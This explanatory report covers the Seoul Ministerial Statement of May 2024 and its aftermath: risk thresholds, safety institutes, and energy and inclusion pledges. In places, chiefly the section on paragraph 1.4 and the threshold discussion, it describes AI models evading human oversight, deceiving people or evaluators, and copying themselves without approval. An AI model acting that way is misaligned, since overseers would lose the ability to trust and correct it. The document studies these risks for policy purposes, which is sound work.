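# The Seoul Ministerial Statement and the AI Global Forum of 22 May 2024

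## How the ministers' meeting came about and how it was organised

Ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union adopted the Seoul Ministerial Statement, a non-binding political text on artificial intelligence, on 22 May 2024. It was the second day of the AI Seoul Summit, which South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted jointly on 21 and 22 May. Under the headings of safety, innovation and inclusivity, the ministers described the dangers they see in the most capable AI models, what their governments plan to do about them, and how they hope to spread the benefits of the technology. The statement is easy to confuse with other texts from the summit that have similar names and some of the same signatories.

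### Bletchley Park and the "mini summit"

The series began with the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. About 150 ministers, heads of AI companies, academics and people from civil society attended, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed on the Bletchley Declaration, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They agreed that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and resolved to build a common scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies in response.

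Some participants wanted to go further, and several suggested that governments would eventually have to make the companies' voluntary promises legally binding. There were also proposals to presume a model dangerous until it was proved safe, and for governments to test models during training as well as before release. The participants left these ideas for the next summits, in South Korea and France, according to the UK government's summary.

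The organisers planned the South Korean meeting as a small one from the start. The UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), issued on the first day at Bletchley, announced that South Korea would co-host a "mini virtual summit" within six months and that France would host the next in-person summit after a year. *MSIT announces the results of the Ministry's attendance* (2023), from South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT, described an even more modest plan for a teleconference to review the follow-up to Bletchley and discuss the agenda for the full second summit. *Second global AI safety summit faces thorny questions, less crowd* (2024), a Reuters report in Daily Sabah, said that Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, had promised a meeting every six months so that governments could keep up with the technology. A small interim meeting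 was a way to keep that promise before France was ready to host.

By April 2024 the plan had grown. The UK government's *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park* (2024) set out a video session for leaders on the first day and an in-person meeting of digital ministers on the second. The ministers' day, which began as something like an add-on to a virtual meeting, became the part of the summit where governments negotiated in person.

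### Four texts in two days

The summit produced three texts on 21 May and one on 22 May.

| Text | Date | Who adopted it | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration | 21 May | Leaders of ten countries and the European Union | General aims for AI governance |
| Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science (annex to the declaration) | 21 May | The same leaders | Cooperation between AI safety institutes |
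| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May | 16 AI companies | How each company will manage severe risks from its own models |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May | Ministers of 27 countries and a representative of the European Union | Severe risks, innovation and inclusivity |

The ten countries that adopted the Seoul Declaration are Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In the text, published by the Australian government as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), their leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals" and asked for national rules that can work alongside one another. In the annex, they listed practical steps that their safety institutes "may" take together, such as sharing information about models, monitoring harms and incidents, and building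 tests jointly, and announced an ambition to form an international network. The next day, all ten countries and 17 others adopted the ministers' text.

The British and South Korean governments secured the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Samsung Electronics and the Chinese firm Zhipu.ai. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the French summit, explaining how it would measure the risks of its models and what level of risk it would consider intolerable. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), a company that could not keep the risk below that level would not develop or deploy the model at all. In the same announcement, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments and added that a voluntary commitment would "obviously"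 need regulation alongside it.

### Frontier AI, safety institutes and the scientific report

The ministers used the term "frontier AI" throughout their safety section without defining it. The usual definition comes from the UK government's text of the Bletchley Declaration, which describes frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the abilities of "today's most advanced models". The governments at Bletchley also included some narrow systems that could cause comparable harm. The definition has no fixed measure, such as an amount of computing power or a test score, so a model that counted in November 2023 may not count two years later.

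AI safety institutes are government-backed bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Britain launched the first at the time of the Bletchley summit, with £100 million of initial funding, and the United States, Japan and Singapore had followed by May 2024, according to the UK government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*. The institutes are meant to give governments their own technical knowledge, so that they don't have to rely entirely on what developers choose to tell them. They don't automatically have power over companies. At Bletchley, the British government relied on companies' promises to let its institute test models before release.

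The third piece of background is the interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI. The British government commissioned it at Bletchley and published it on 17 May 2024, five days before the ministers met, with a full edition to follow in January 2025, according to the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. Bengio (2024) explained in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that he chaired the work and took the UN's climate panel as a model. Seventy-five experts contributed. Thirty countries (the 28 from Bletchley plus Mexico and New Zealand), the European Union and the United Nations nominated an advisory panel, but the writers had full discretion over the content.

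The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) sorted the risks into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as job losses or damage to the environment. It found no strong evidence that the systems of the time could support the development of biological weapons, and it reported broad agreement that they lacked the abilities needed to escape human control. The experts disagreed about how fast the abilities of future systems would grow and how plausible a loss of control was. These findings help to explain why the ministers used conditional language in their safety section, which was mostly about models that did not exist yet.

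### What the statement obliges a state to do

The Seoul Ministerial Statement created no new legal duties for the governments that adopted it in May 2024, and their parliaments never had to vote on it. A treaty binds a state because the state has formally consented to be bound, normally by ratifying it. The statement has no ratification clause, no date of entry into force, no body to check compliance and no penalties.

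The statement's verbs are also noncommittal. In the version that the Australian government published, the ministers "affirm our shared intent", "encourage" developers, "aim towards" compatible testing and "plan to" share good practice "as appropriate". They also acknowledge their "different domestic capacities", which leaves room for a poorer state to do less. They state an "ambition" to develop proposals before the French summit for the thresholds at which a model's risk would count as severe. The safety section has no sentence as strong as "we are committed", a phrase that appears only in the sections on innovation and inclusivity, where it covers things like AI education and access to computing resources for small firms and universities.

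Some duties that the ministers mentioned are binding, including those in the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, but they bind the states that joined those treaties regardless of the Seoul meeting. The ministers did not take up the more ambitious ideas from Bletchley of turning the companies' promises into law and presuming that untested models are dangerous.

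A government that adopts such a text takes on a political obligation. It has endorsed a description of the risks and a programme of work, and other governments, journalists and its own parliament can ask what came of them. Officials can also cite the text at home when they want money or staff for a testing body. The pressure this creates probably varies a great deal between countries. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea’s Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit* pointed to the host country's trouble passing AI legislation before the summit as a "sobering reminder" of how hard it is to act on such pledges.

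### The Ministers' Session

The ministers met at the Korea Institute of Science and Technology in Seoul. Lee Jong-ho, South Korea's minister of science and ICT, and Michelle Donelan, Britain's secretary of state for science, innovation and technology, co-chaired the meeting. The programme in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) provided for representatives of the 30 countries behind the scientific report, the European Union and the United Nations, along with "key figures" from industry, academia and civil society. Company representatives attended, but only governments adopted the statement. South Korea also held the AI Global Forum, its own conference for officials, companies and experts, there the same day.

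Lee opened by saying that generative AI had developed faster over the previous six months than he and Donelan had expected when they met at Bletchley. Asia Business Daily's *Minister Lee Jong-ho of the Ministry of Science and ICT* reported that he wanted "concrete and practical measures" and a discussion of what governments must do to make societies resilient to AI's side effects.

In the first part of the session, titled "action to strengthen AI safety", participants were to present the work of their national safety institutes, discuss the norms and practices that would make AI safe, and look for further ways for experts to cooperate across borders. They were also to use the interim scientific report to discuss risks from current and near-future frontier models, ways to reduce them, and the next steps towards the report's final edition. Shoji Nishida, Japan's parliamentary vice-minister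 for internal affairs and communications, introduced the safety institute that Japan had launched that February. He said it would work with partners abroad on an interoperable standard for assessing AI risk, according to his ministry's *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji’s participation* (2024).

The second part, "approach for sustainability and resilience", dealt with harms of a more familiar kind. The programme named four:

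- threats to energy supply and the environment
- effects on the labour market
- the mass production of misinformation and disinformation
- the strengthening of unethical bias

Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications mentioned the first three in its account of the discussion but not bias, though this may only reflect what its officials chose to record.

"Sustainability" here referred both to the environment and to AI development itself. Lee had raised a similar environmental concern at Bletchley, where he argued for low-power chips to address AI's electricity use and carbon emissions. The UK government described the second meaning in the programme, where it said resilience was meant to make AI's "technological and industrial advancement" sustainable. On this reasoning, a government protects workers and voters from AI's worst effects partly so that the public will go on accepting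 the technology.

At the press briefing afterwards, Lee announced that South Korea would open its own AI safety institute at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute in Daejeon, as Daum's *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI* (2024) reported.

### The wider agenda and the charge of dilution

The Seoul meeting broadened the agenda of Bletchley's AI Safety Summit, making safety one of three priorities. Yoon Suk Yeol, then South Korea's president, presented this change as the purpose of the meeting. He argued that AI needs free and open research to bring growth and help with problems such as climate change, and that its benefits should reach people "regardless of where they live and how much they earn". In *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit* (Yoon, 2024), he tied this to his government's 2023 Digital Bill of Rights, a charter whose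 five principles include safety and innovation.

Seoul broke with Bletchley less sharply than the change of name suggests. The governments at Bletchley had already written about inclusive growth and the digital divide, and one of that summit's five objectives was to show how safe AI could do good around the world. Some of Bletchley's critics had asked for a wider agenda because they thought the summit had dwelt on speculative dangers at the expense of harms already happening. Adam Cantwell-Corn of the British campaign group Connected by Data told Computer Weekly (*AI Seoul Summit review*, 2024) that the broader framing was the main positive of the Seoul meeting.

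Others thought the summit had lost focus. Many international bodies already discuss AI's benefits and its ordinary harms, while a summit devoted to the safety of the most advanced models was new. Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson of the Washington think tank CSIS conceded in *The AI Seoul Summit* that this criticism "has some merit". They also noted that attendance was down and news coverage slightly lower, which they thought natural for a "mini summit".

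They replied that the meeting still had substantive results. Japan, South Korea and Canada had announced their own safety institutes, the European Union had suggested that its AI Office would do the same job, and ten countries and the European Union had agreed that these bodies should work as a network. CSIS saw Seoul as the point at which the idea of a safety institute, established at Bletchley, reached international scale.

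This is a fair defence of the summit, but it does little for the ministers' text, because the network came from the leaders' annex of 21 May and the new institutes were national decisions. What the ministers wrote about safety is a stronger defence against the charge of dilution than the three headings suggest. Safety takes up six of the thirteen numbered paragraphs under those headings, more than either innovation or inclusivity. The ministers also named particular dangerous abilities, whereas the governments at Bletchley had mostly named fields of concern, such as biotechnology and cybersecurity.

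Duffy and Fendorf (2024) wrote in *Cyber Week in Review*, a Council on Foreign Relations bulletin, that the summit had a "much lighter civil society presence" than Bletchley and that most participants from outside government came from large AI developers. Matt Davies of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told Computer Weekly that the shortage of trade unions and civil society groups had also been a big criticism of Bletchley, and that the organisers had not necessarily fixed it in Seoul.

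## What the ministers agreed about severe risks

The ministers agreed that the most capable AI models could pose "severe risks", described two of them, and planned to work out the threshold at which a model becomes that dangerous. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) covers this in paragraphs 1.1 to 1.6 and closing paragraphs W2 and W3. The ministers hoped to have proposals ready before the French summit of February 2025, but they produced no joint proposal by then. Most of today's thresholds are ones that AI companies wrote for themselves.

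### The six safety paragraphs

Paragraph 1.1 is the most general. The ministers want protection against "the full spectrum of AI risks", including those posed by current systems and by systems not yet built. They list principles such as transparency, privacy and meaningful human oversight, and encourage everyone who develops or deploys AI to prevent harm and remedy any that occurs.

In paragraph 1.2 the ministers turn to their own governments, which have a role in:

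- setting up frameworks to manage the risks of frontier models that are "commercially or publicly available" in their countries
- promoting credible outside evaluation of models that developers build in their countries, if those models could pose severe risks
- identifying risk thresholds, together with companies, academics, civil society and other countries

On a plain reading, a country like Chile or Kenya would write rules for the foreign models its citizens use, while the few countries where the developers work would be responsible for getting those models tested.

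In the same paragraph, the ministers list the criteria for judging a model, without ranking them. The criteria are its capabilities (what it can do), its propensities (what it tends to do), its limitations, its safeguards and how well these hold up under deliberate attack, its foreseeable uses and misuses, the setting in which people use it, and its reach.

Paragraph 1.3 covers the first severe risk, that a model could "meaningfully assist" non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or the means of delivering them. The ministers cite the conventions on chemical and biological weapons and UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires every state to keep such weapons away from non-state actors. They don't mention nuclear or radiological weapons, which many companies group with chemical and biological ones.

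A lot hangs on "meaningfully", since a search engine also helps people to learn chemistry. A group at the University of California, Berkeley suggested a way to pin it down. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, proposed comparing the model with what people can already get from the internet, scientific papers and technical manuals. The risk becomes intolerable when the model is substantially more useful than those sources for planning and carrying out an attack. ("Substantially" needs pinning down too, but at least a tester can measure a difference.)

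The other severe risk, in paragraph 1.4, is that a model could evade human oversight, for example by getting around its safeguards, manipulating or deceiving people, or copying and modifying itself without human approval. Here the ministers refer to a model's "capability or propensity", but in the weapons paragraph only to its capability. The difference makes sense because a model's own tendencies are part of the danger if it escapes oversight, whereas a terrorist who uses a model supplies the bad intention. The ministers also ask for more empirical data on highly autonomous systems, which is reasonable given how much the experts who contributed to the interim scientific report disagreed about loss of control.

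In paragraph 1.5, the ministers support dialogue with developers and reaffirm that developers have a "particular responsibility" for the safety of their systems. In paragraph 1.6, they set out what their AI safety institutes plan to do together.

### What W2 and W3 promise

In the Seoul Ministerial Statement, the ministers "resolve to work together" on future scientific reports about AI risk. They also look forward to the full edition of the interim report, which Bengio's team published on time.

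W3 is the paragraph that made the news. The ministers "plan to collaborate" with companies, civil society and academics to identify the thresholds and define the capabilities that could pose severe risks, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the French summit. So a government could adopt the statement, take part in some discussions, reject every proposal and still have done what W3 describes. The ministers also did not say what should happen when a model crosses a threshold.

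The British government described this more boldly on the day. Its press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, said countries were agreeing for the first time "to develop shared risk thresholds", and would agree when a model's capabilities could pose severe risks. The word "shared" does not appear in W3. The press release also mentions the "ambition" of developing proposals a paragraph later, but the bolder version spread further. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* reported a commitment to agree on thresholds collectively.

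"Red lines" is also a poor description of what the ministers had in mind. People use the term in different ways, but Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, define a red line as a capability that is unacceptable whatever safeguards surround it. The thresholds in W3 mark the level at which risk would be severe "absent appropriate mitigations", so a model that reaches one might still be acceptable with good safeguards.

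### One model on both sides of the line

An invented example shows how much safeguards matter. Suppose a company builds a model with strong knowledge of biology. Testers recruit 300 volunteers without laboratory training and give them harmless planning exercises that stand in for weapons work. The company and its government have agreed beforehand that the risk is severe if a model raises the success rate by more than 10 percentage points compared with an ordinary search engine.

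| What the 100 volunteers in each group use | How many succeed | Increase over search engine |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine only | 20 | – |
| Model with safeguards | 24 | 4 points |
| Same model without safeguards | 45 | 25 points |

With its safeguards on, the model refuses dangerous requests and the company closes suspicious accounts, so the risk is well below the threshold. If the company publishes the model for anyone to download, or thieves copy it, people can remove the safeguards and the relevant figure becomes 25 points. This is why deployment context and reach are among the ministers' criteria.

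W3 points to the bottom row, because the ministers wanted to know how severe the risk would be without mitigations. But paragraph 1.2 includes safeguards among the things to consider when assessing a model, which points to the middle row. Although the ministers didn't say so explicitly, a sensible regulator would want both results, the first to decide whether the model needs strong safeguards and the second to check that they work.

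The 10-point line is a capability threshold, since it measures what people can do with the model's help. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish this from a risk threshold in the strict sense, which limits the likelihood and severity of actual harm. For example, American aviation regulators say the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are better in principle, because they directly specify how much harm society will accept. But because estimates of AI risk are still so unreliable, they advise companies to use risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, and to rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

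### What the wording leaves out

The ministers did not define frontier AI, so two governments could disagree in good faith about whether the statement covers a particular model. The companies' commitments of the day before do define it, and the models covered by their definition change as models improve. Koessler and colleagues point out that this definition drops the word "today's" from the Bletchley wording and refers to "the most advanced models".

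The phrase "commercially or publicly available" in paragraph 1.2 leaves a larger gap. If a company uses a powerful model only in-house, for example to write code or to help develop its next model, the governments' role in setting up frameworks doesn't extend to it. Such a model could still evade oversight or be stolen. The gap is only partial, because the ministers put no such limit on outside evaluations or on the thresholds, which are meant to cover design and development as well as use.

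The ministers didn't name cyberattack as a severe risk, though their wording doesn't rule it out, since they say only that severe risks "could" arise in the two ways they describe. The omission looks odd now. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), Jackson, Raman and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work in a Chinese state-sponsored spying campaign in 2025. They also compare AI companies' cyber thresholds. OpenAI's highest level, "Critical", applies if a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a single high-level goal. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that its test results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating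 for both models.

### From Seoul to Paris

The governments had just under nine months to develop their proposals. Much of the public work came from academics and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD ran a public consultation from July to October 2024 and surveyed experts that autumn. Schuett and Robert Trager of Oxford presented preliminary results with OECD staff that November, according to an OECD meeting summary (2025).

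Schuett and colleagues asked 166 experts, of 379 invited, how far they agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 to 2. On average, the experts agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56) and disagreed most strongly that companies alone should set them (−1.43). They also tended to disagree that governments alone should set them (−0.42). They were most divided over whether to define some thresholds by training compute (the amount of calculation that goes into making a model), which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger.

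Company respondents were also less enthusiastic than others about having to notify an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold (0.5 against 1.33). An important weakness, acknowledged in the paper, is that the survey had no direct question about whether thresholds are a good idea.

The Berkeley group came closer to what W3 describes. Raman and colleagues circulated a draft in November 2024 and suggested thresholds for eight kinds of risk in the February 2025 version. A model would pose an intolerable risk if, for example, it could replicate itself or persistently deceive its evaluators about its abilities. Their list included cyberattacks as well as large-scale discrimination and job losses, and they argued for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety. *Policy Recommendations for the AI Action Summit*, from the think tank CFG, also asked governments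 to establish interim thresholds and agree on standard terms at the summit.

Britain's institute and the OECD held a session on risk thresholds in Paris on 7 February 2025, three days before the main summit. The programme, OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI*, refers to the "ambition" ministers had agreed in Seoul and lists speakers from Google DeepMind, Meta, the EU's AI Office and the nuclear safety field. Participants debated whether AI is too new and too general for the precise limits that nuclear regulators use. Some objected that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. The organisers' account, OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, contains open questions but no proposed threshold. They wrote that the Paris discussions had "started this urgent process", although the plan had been to have proposals ready by then.

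The final statement of the AI Action Summit (2025) contains nothing on thresholds or severe risks. Its signatories gave priority to access to AI, innovation, jobs and sustainability, and on safety they only noted the voluntary commitments from Bletchley and Seoul. Fifty-eight countries, including China, signed it, as did the European Union and the African Union Commission. Six of the 27 countries that had adopted the Seoul Ministerial Statement are not among the signatories: Britain, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United States.

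Britain said the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. JD Vance, the US vice-president, told the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* described a wider shift from safety to AI adoption, which the French hosts had wanted.

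Politics probably doesn't fully explain the missing proposals. In October 2024, before the American election, the OECD was still asking experts what kinds of threshold there should be and who should set them. Nearly a year after Paris, Jackson and colleagues found that nobody had published an authoritative, universally accepted set. The companies' approaches differed widely. Meta based its cyber thresholds on outcomes, such as the automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network, while Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged cyber risk without specifying any threshold.

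The ministers' statement may still have had some influence. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) dates the start of threshold-setting for AI to the statement and the companies' commitments. But the commitments seem the more likely cause of what the companies did, since the companies had promised to publish their own frameworks.

### Thresholds in law

The European Union has gone further than any other signatory. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, and its provider has extra duties. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary guide to fulfilling them. A company that signs it must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. It must describe the safeguards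 each tier requires and allow a margin of safety. It may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has found the risks acceptable.

The company also decides what "acceptable" means. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the main protection is that companies must define their tiers in advance, so they can't relax them just before a launch. This differs from W3, under which governments were going to help identify the thresholds. It also leaves companies with much of the power that the experts in the OECD survey least wanted them to have alone, although they must justify their choices to the EU's AI Office.

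The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. They cover risks including cyber offence, chemical and biological incidents, and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Providers must notify the European Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so officials can learn about a model before the public does.

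South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life if the system exceeds a compute threshold. The threshold, which the government sets by decree at 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, does not measure how dangerous a model is.

In the United States, California came closest to putting a number on severity. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve dangers such as help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's control. Large developers must publish the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose such a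 risk. They must also send the state summaries of how they assessed the risks from in-house use, which addresses part of the gap in paragraph 1.2. New York followed with its RAISE Act in December 2025.

These laws bind companies in particular markets and do little to settle what governments should jointly require. Britain is now seeking international agreement again on human oversight, the subject of paragraph 1.4. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Prime Minister Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, independent checks, disclosure of risks and incidents, and beneficial use.

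### The safety institutes and their network

Under paragraph 1.6, the institutes were to share good practice and test data, work together on guidelines for safety testing, and take account of different languages and cultures. The paragraph has been carried out more fully than W3, perhaps because it was less demanding.

The network that the leaders had proposed on 21 May first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, with nine countries and the European Union as members. On 27 November, South Korea, one of the members, opened the institute that Lee had announced in Seoul. The institute has its offices in Pangyo, near Seoul, and the AI Basic Act has since given it a legal basis.

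Members have run joint tests close to what the ministers described, including a 2025 exercise on AI agents in several languages. The European Commission also gave the network a small role in its code of practice. Companies looking for systemic risks must consider relevant information from the network if the AI Office has endorsed it for that purpose.

Some members have moved away from the word "safety". Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. In December 2025 the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator.

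## Innovation, energy use and inclusion in the statement and at the AI Global Forum

In the statement they adopted at the AI Seoul Summit, the ministers use their firmest phrase, "we are committed", four times in the paragraphs on innovation (2.1 to 2.4) and inclusivity (3.1 to 3.3). But these commitments are vague, and the ministers only "encourage" companies to do better on energy use, which was on that afternoon's agenda.

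### What the ministers committed themselves to

In paragraph 2.1, the ministers recognise that governments should fund AI research, train workers and write rules, including rules on personal data and copyright. In 2.2, they describe how AI could improve administration, welfare, education and healthcare, for instance by automating procedures to make public services easier to use. They also "intend to support" the adoption of AI in manufacturing, logistics and finance.

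Two of the four commitments are in paragraph 2.3. The ministers commit to making "AI-related resources" easier to get for small firms, start-ups, universities and "even individuals", and to making more of them available to researchers. They presumably meant computing power, data and models, though they didn't say so. They added that access must respect intellectual property. This is hard because much of the data developers want is other people's writing, pictures and music, and the ministers did not say whether developers need permission to train models on it.

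The inclusivity paragraphs begin with the principle that everyone, including vulnerable groups, should share in AI's benefits. The ministers then commit to AI education and digital literacy (3.2) and to advances in AI that could help with problems such as climate change, disease and food security (3.3). They "recognize the need" for joint research and training with developing countries and want those countries to take part in discussions about governing AI, but they promise them no money or computing power.

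| Wording | What it covers | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| "we are committed" | Access to AI resources; AI education; AI for global problems | 2.3, 3.2, 3.3 |
| "we intend" | AI in industry; inclusive development of AI | 2.2, 3.1 |
| "we plan" | Joint work by safety institutes; risk thresholds | 1.6, W3 |
| "we seek" | Linguistic and cultural diversity; a voice for developing countries | 3.2, 3.3 |
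| "we encourage" | Accountability of developers; energy use and efficient technology | 1.1, 2.4 |

The verbs alone show little about how much a government took on. A country that already ran a grant scheme for start-ups could say it was "supporting an environment conducive to AI-driven innovation" without doing anything new. The ministers set no sum of money, number of students or date for any of the four commitments, while their "plan" to identify risk thresholds, though more weakly worded, had a deadline. Most governments were already doing what they committed to, which probably made it easy to agree.

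Weaker wording was sometimes still followed by action. The ministers only "seek to ensure" that AI reflects different languages and cultures, but the safety institutes have since tested AI agents in several languages.

### Energy use and low-power chips

Paragraph 2.4 begins with "sustainability and resilience in the ecosystem for AI innovation". The ministers encourage developers and deployers to "take into consideration" their environmental footprint, such as the energy and resources they consume. They also encourage "efforts by companies to promote the development and use" of efficient models, low-power AI chips and environmentally friendly data centres. They do not ask anyone here to use less electricity, so a company could consider its footprint and promote efficient chips while doubling its consumption every year.

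The paragraph has no target, no agreed way to measure energy use and no duty to report it. Between its two sentences on the environment, the ministers welcome efforts to "explore measures" for retraining workers, which is the closest they come to addressing AI's effects on jobs.

Low-power AI chips were important to South Korea. Before the summit, Song Sang-hoon, a senior official at the science ministry, promised "a new global agenda" built on the country's plans for AI and semiconductors, including low-power ones, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government*. Afterwards, in a UK government press release, Lee Jong-ho pledged to strengthen cooperation among safety institutes and "share successful cases of low-power AI chips" to help limit the harm that AI's spread does to energy supplies and the environment.

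South Korea makes chips, so it has a commercial reason to favour low-power semiconductors as a remedy for AI's energy use, though that doesn't make the remedy a bad one. This interest affected how South Koreans heard about the meeting. Asia Business Daily's *Promoting Low-Power AI Semiconductors* led with the chips, while the British release had severe risks in its headline.

Efficient chips reduce the energy each task needs, but total consumption also depends on how many tasks people run. A hypothetical company that answers 100 million queries a day at 1 watt-hour each uses 100 megawatt-hours a day. If it installs chips that halve the energy per query but the number of queries triples, its daily consumption rises by half, to 150 megawatt-hours (300 million queries at half a watt-hour each). With these chips, consumption rises if queries more than double.

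Across the industry, too, the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* by the International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body. Yet electricity use grew by 17 per cent in 2025 at data centres overall, and by 50 per cent at those built mainly for AI.

Growth in the number of users can't explain this alone. The main AI providers reported that active users tripled over a year, which a tenfold gain in efficiency would have more than offset if people had kept using AI in the same way. But people increasingly use it to generate video, work through hard problems or carry out long tasks as an agent, and the IEA estimates that these uses can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query. Companies also need electricity to train models, however many people use them.

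Data centres of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to a 2026 IEA analysis, which projected that they would use 950 TWh by 2030, or around 3 per cent of the world total. Their 2025 use was about 1.7 per cent of the world's consumption, which was 28,600 TWh according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). The agency's newest projection, from November 2026, is slightly higher, at roughly 1,000 TWh a year by 2030 in a scenario based on governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

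These shares are small globally, but data centres cluster in particular places and can strain the local grid. The ministers in Seoul could have asked technology companies to disclose their energy use more systematically but did not, and two years later the IEA is still asking for this.

The Paris summit of February 2025 paid more attention to AI's energy use. Its final statement welcomed an observatory on AI's energy impact, run with the IEA. Participants also launched the Coalition for Sustainable AI, in which governments, companies and researchers collaborate on environmental projects. The Global Green Growth Institute's *Advancing Sustainable AI for Green Growth* lists South Korea among the important stakeholders. Better data and joint projects fill part of the gap in paragraph 2.4, but they don't limit anyone's energy consumption.

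The statement gives less attention to disinformation and bias than to energy. Both were on the agenda for the second part of the Ministers' Session, but neither word appears in the statement. The ministers do mention "manipulation and deception", but as ways a model might evade human oversight, which is a different problem from the spread of fake news before an election. The pledge that companies announced at the AI Global Forum, in the same building that day, does mention disinformation.

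### The AI Global Forum

The forum ran from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m., with a high-level roundtable before lunch and expert sessions afterwards, which the organisers streamed on YouTube. The Ministers' Session was due to run from 2.20 to 5.40 p.m., so anyone who attended all of it would have missed most of the expert sessions, although CSIS reported that the two events had mostly the same participants.

Sources differ on which ministry was in charge. CSIS named South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs as the organiser, and the foreign minister, Cho Tae-yul, told the audience "we have designed the sessions". But the science ministry had briefed reporters on the timetable, its vice-minister gave a keynote in one session, and Lee announced the companies' pledge. The two ministries probably shared the work.

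Han Duck-soo, then prime minister, opened the forum by arguing for safety on economic grounds, calling it "a crucial factor determining sustainability in the global market", The Korea Times' *Global tech giants call for responsible AI development at Seoul forum* reported. He also linked safety to inclusion, saying that AI safety could not be "truly achieved" until the most vulnerable had access to the means they needed, according to the description of a clip in AFP's *SKorea's Prime Minister gives opening remarks at AI Global Forum*. Asia Business Daily's *Commitment to Responsible AI Development* reported that he gave a South Korean project to support digital transformation in south-east Asia as an example of help for other countries.

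Cho (2024), in *Opening Remarks*, was more concerned with the number of international bodies already writing rules for AI. If they don't coordinate, he argued, companies will face a patchwork of regulations and people will be unsure of their rights. He thought policymakers were "ill-equipped" to handle generative AI alone, so the forum brought in companies and outside experts. He also wanted South Korea, as a producer of both AI software and hardware, to help shape the rules.

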